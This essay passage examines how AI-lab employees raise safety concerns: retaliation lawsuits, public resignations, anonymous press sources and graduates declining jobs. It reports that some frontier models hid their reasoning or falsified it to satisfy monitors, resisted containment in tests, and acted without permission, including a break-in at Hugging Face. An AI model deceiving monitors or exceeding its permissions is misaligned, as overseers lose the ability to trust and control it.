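Even under a well-written law, it can be hard to prove why someone was fired. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her colleagues may not be able to either. If they suspect retaliation, they could be deterred from raising concerns themselves, even if they are wrong.

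Devin Kim's lawsuit shows how the law shapes a whistleblower's argument. Kim joined xAI in 2024, rose to a leadership position, and says that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The phrasing makes sense because California's general whistleblower law protects complaints about illegality, and SB 53 did not yet exist when he lost his job. A claim that the chatbot was merely dangerous would have been weaker in court. xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations.

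AIWI wants Congress to create a legal presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the employer can show another reason. This would help in a case like the executive's, where the timing is the main evidence. It could also tempt someone who expects to be fired for poor work to file a report first, although the employer could cite earlier performance reviews.

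### Leaving in public

Few tech workers ever quit over a harmful product (about 5% in Miller and Coldicutt's survey), and most who do attract no attention. Some resignations at the frontier AI companies have made the news. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February.

The resignation with the most visible aftermath was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic, on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Under OpenAI's old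 exit agreement, a former employee who made that criticism of OpenAI would have risked losing their shares.

Hirschman worried that people who leave take their complaints with them. In this case, two people who stayed repeated part of the complaint under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increases with seniority. Both are senior and would be hard to replace, like the engineers in the interviews who managed to change something. Their openness therefore doesn't show that a recruit could speak as openly.

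Coxon's post then went viral, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Both companies had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission, including the break-in at Hugging Face, so Coxon's resignation should not get credit for all this. Coxon may have helped by making a technical worry easy to report as a story about a person. But OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, so the pauses were partial or brief.

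### What two dozen anonymous sources can show

Most staff who talk to reporters don't give their names. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

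Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives did not understand how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company denied that staff were worried. Anthropic's point about internal models is a fair objection to the idea of limiting models to internal use, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

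Anonymous accounts like these can establish that a debate is going on, because more than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same one, and a reporter who knows their identities can check where they work. Some details also have outside support. For example, the companies have shown mathematical results from unreleased models, which confirms that they have stronger systems than the public can use.

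The accounts can't show how many employees agree. The two companies together had roughly 10,000 staff by mid-2026, so even if every source worked at one of them, Axios heard from about one employee in 400. The sources could be accurately describing the views of a majority, or those of a few worried teams whose members mostly talk to each other. People who contact a reporter, or agree to talk to one, usually want something to change. If many of the two dozen sources heard about the same test from the same colleague, their accounts are also not independent.

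Readers can't judge an anonymous source's expertise or motives either. A researcher who ran the containment tests and a salesperson who heard about them secondhand could both be described as "familiar with" the debates. Named statements are easier to judge because anyone can look up what Hubinger works on, for example, and hold him to what he said. But requiring names would exclude everyone except those who can safely give them, such as executives and senior researchers.

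SB 53 would, in principle, have given these sources an alternative. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model inside the company, so a safety researcher who thought an unreleased model might escape control could report it to the attorney general. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Someone who wants the company to stop may therefore think that going to a journalist is more likely to work, even though they would have less protection.

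### Turning the job down

Workers risk least by objecting to an employer before they join, when they have no shares to forfeit and no contract to break. For *Entering the Techlash*, Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 students about to graduate in computing from the University of Colorado Boulder. They did not tell the students beforehand that the study was about ethics, which should have reduced self-selection and the urge to sound principled.

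Most of the students could describe work they would refuse, such as building something that would directly cause a death. Yet almost all said they would overlook most ethical problems for a high enough salary, which seemed to surprise some of them. One admitted it was hypocritical to take $400,000 a year from Facebook and planned to do it for only a couple of years. Unvested shares could make that plan harder to keep, since another instalment is usually still to come.

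None of the 12 students thought that knowing about ethics would help them get a job, and one believed that companies preferred people who did as they were told. If applicants hide their concerns for this reason, employers will hear fewer of them and may conclude that new recruits don't care. A sample of 12 from one university can't show how common the belief is, but the 129 students and recent graduates in the later survey also gave ethics a low priority, ranking it last among six considerations.

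Only one student talked about joining a company to make it "slightly less evil". Another had turned down Tesla because of how it reportedly treated women and minorities, reasoning that an intern could change nothing. The student was probably right about interns, but a company rarely learns why a candidate lost interest, so it has no complaint to respond to. Refusals could still hurt a company if enough good applicants made the same choice. Frances Haugen, who leaked internal research from Facebook in 2021, told the US Senate that the company struggled to hire, which left projects understaffed. She said this led to scandals that made hiring even harder. By her account, the engineers who stayed away put pressure on Facebook, but their absence also contributed to some harm to its users.
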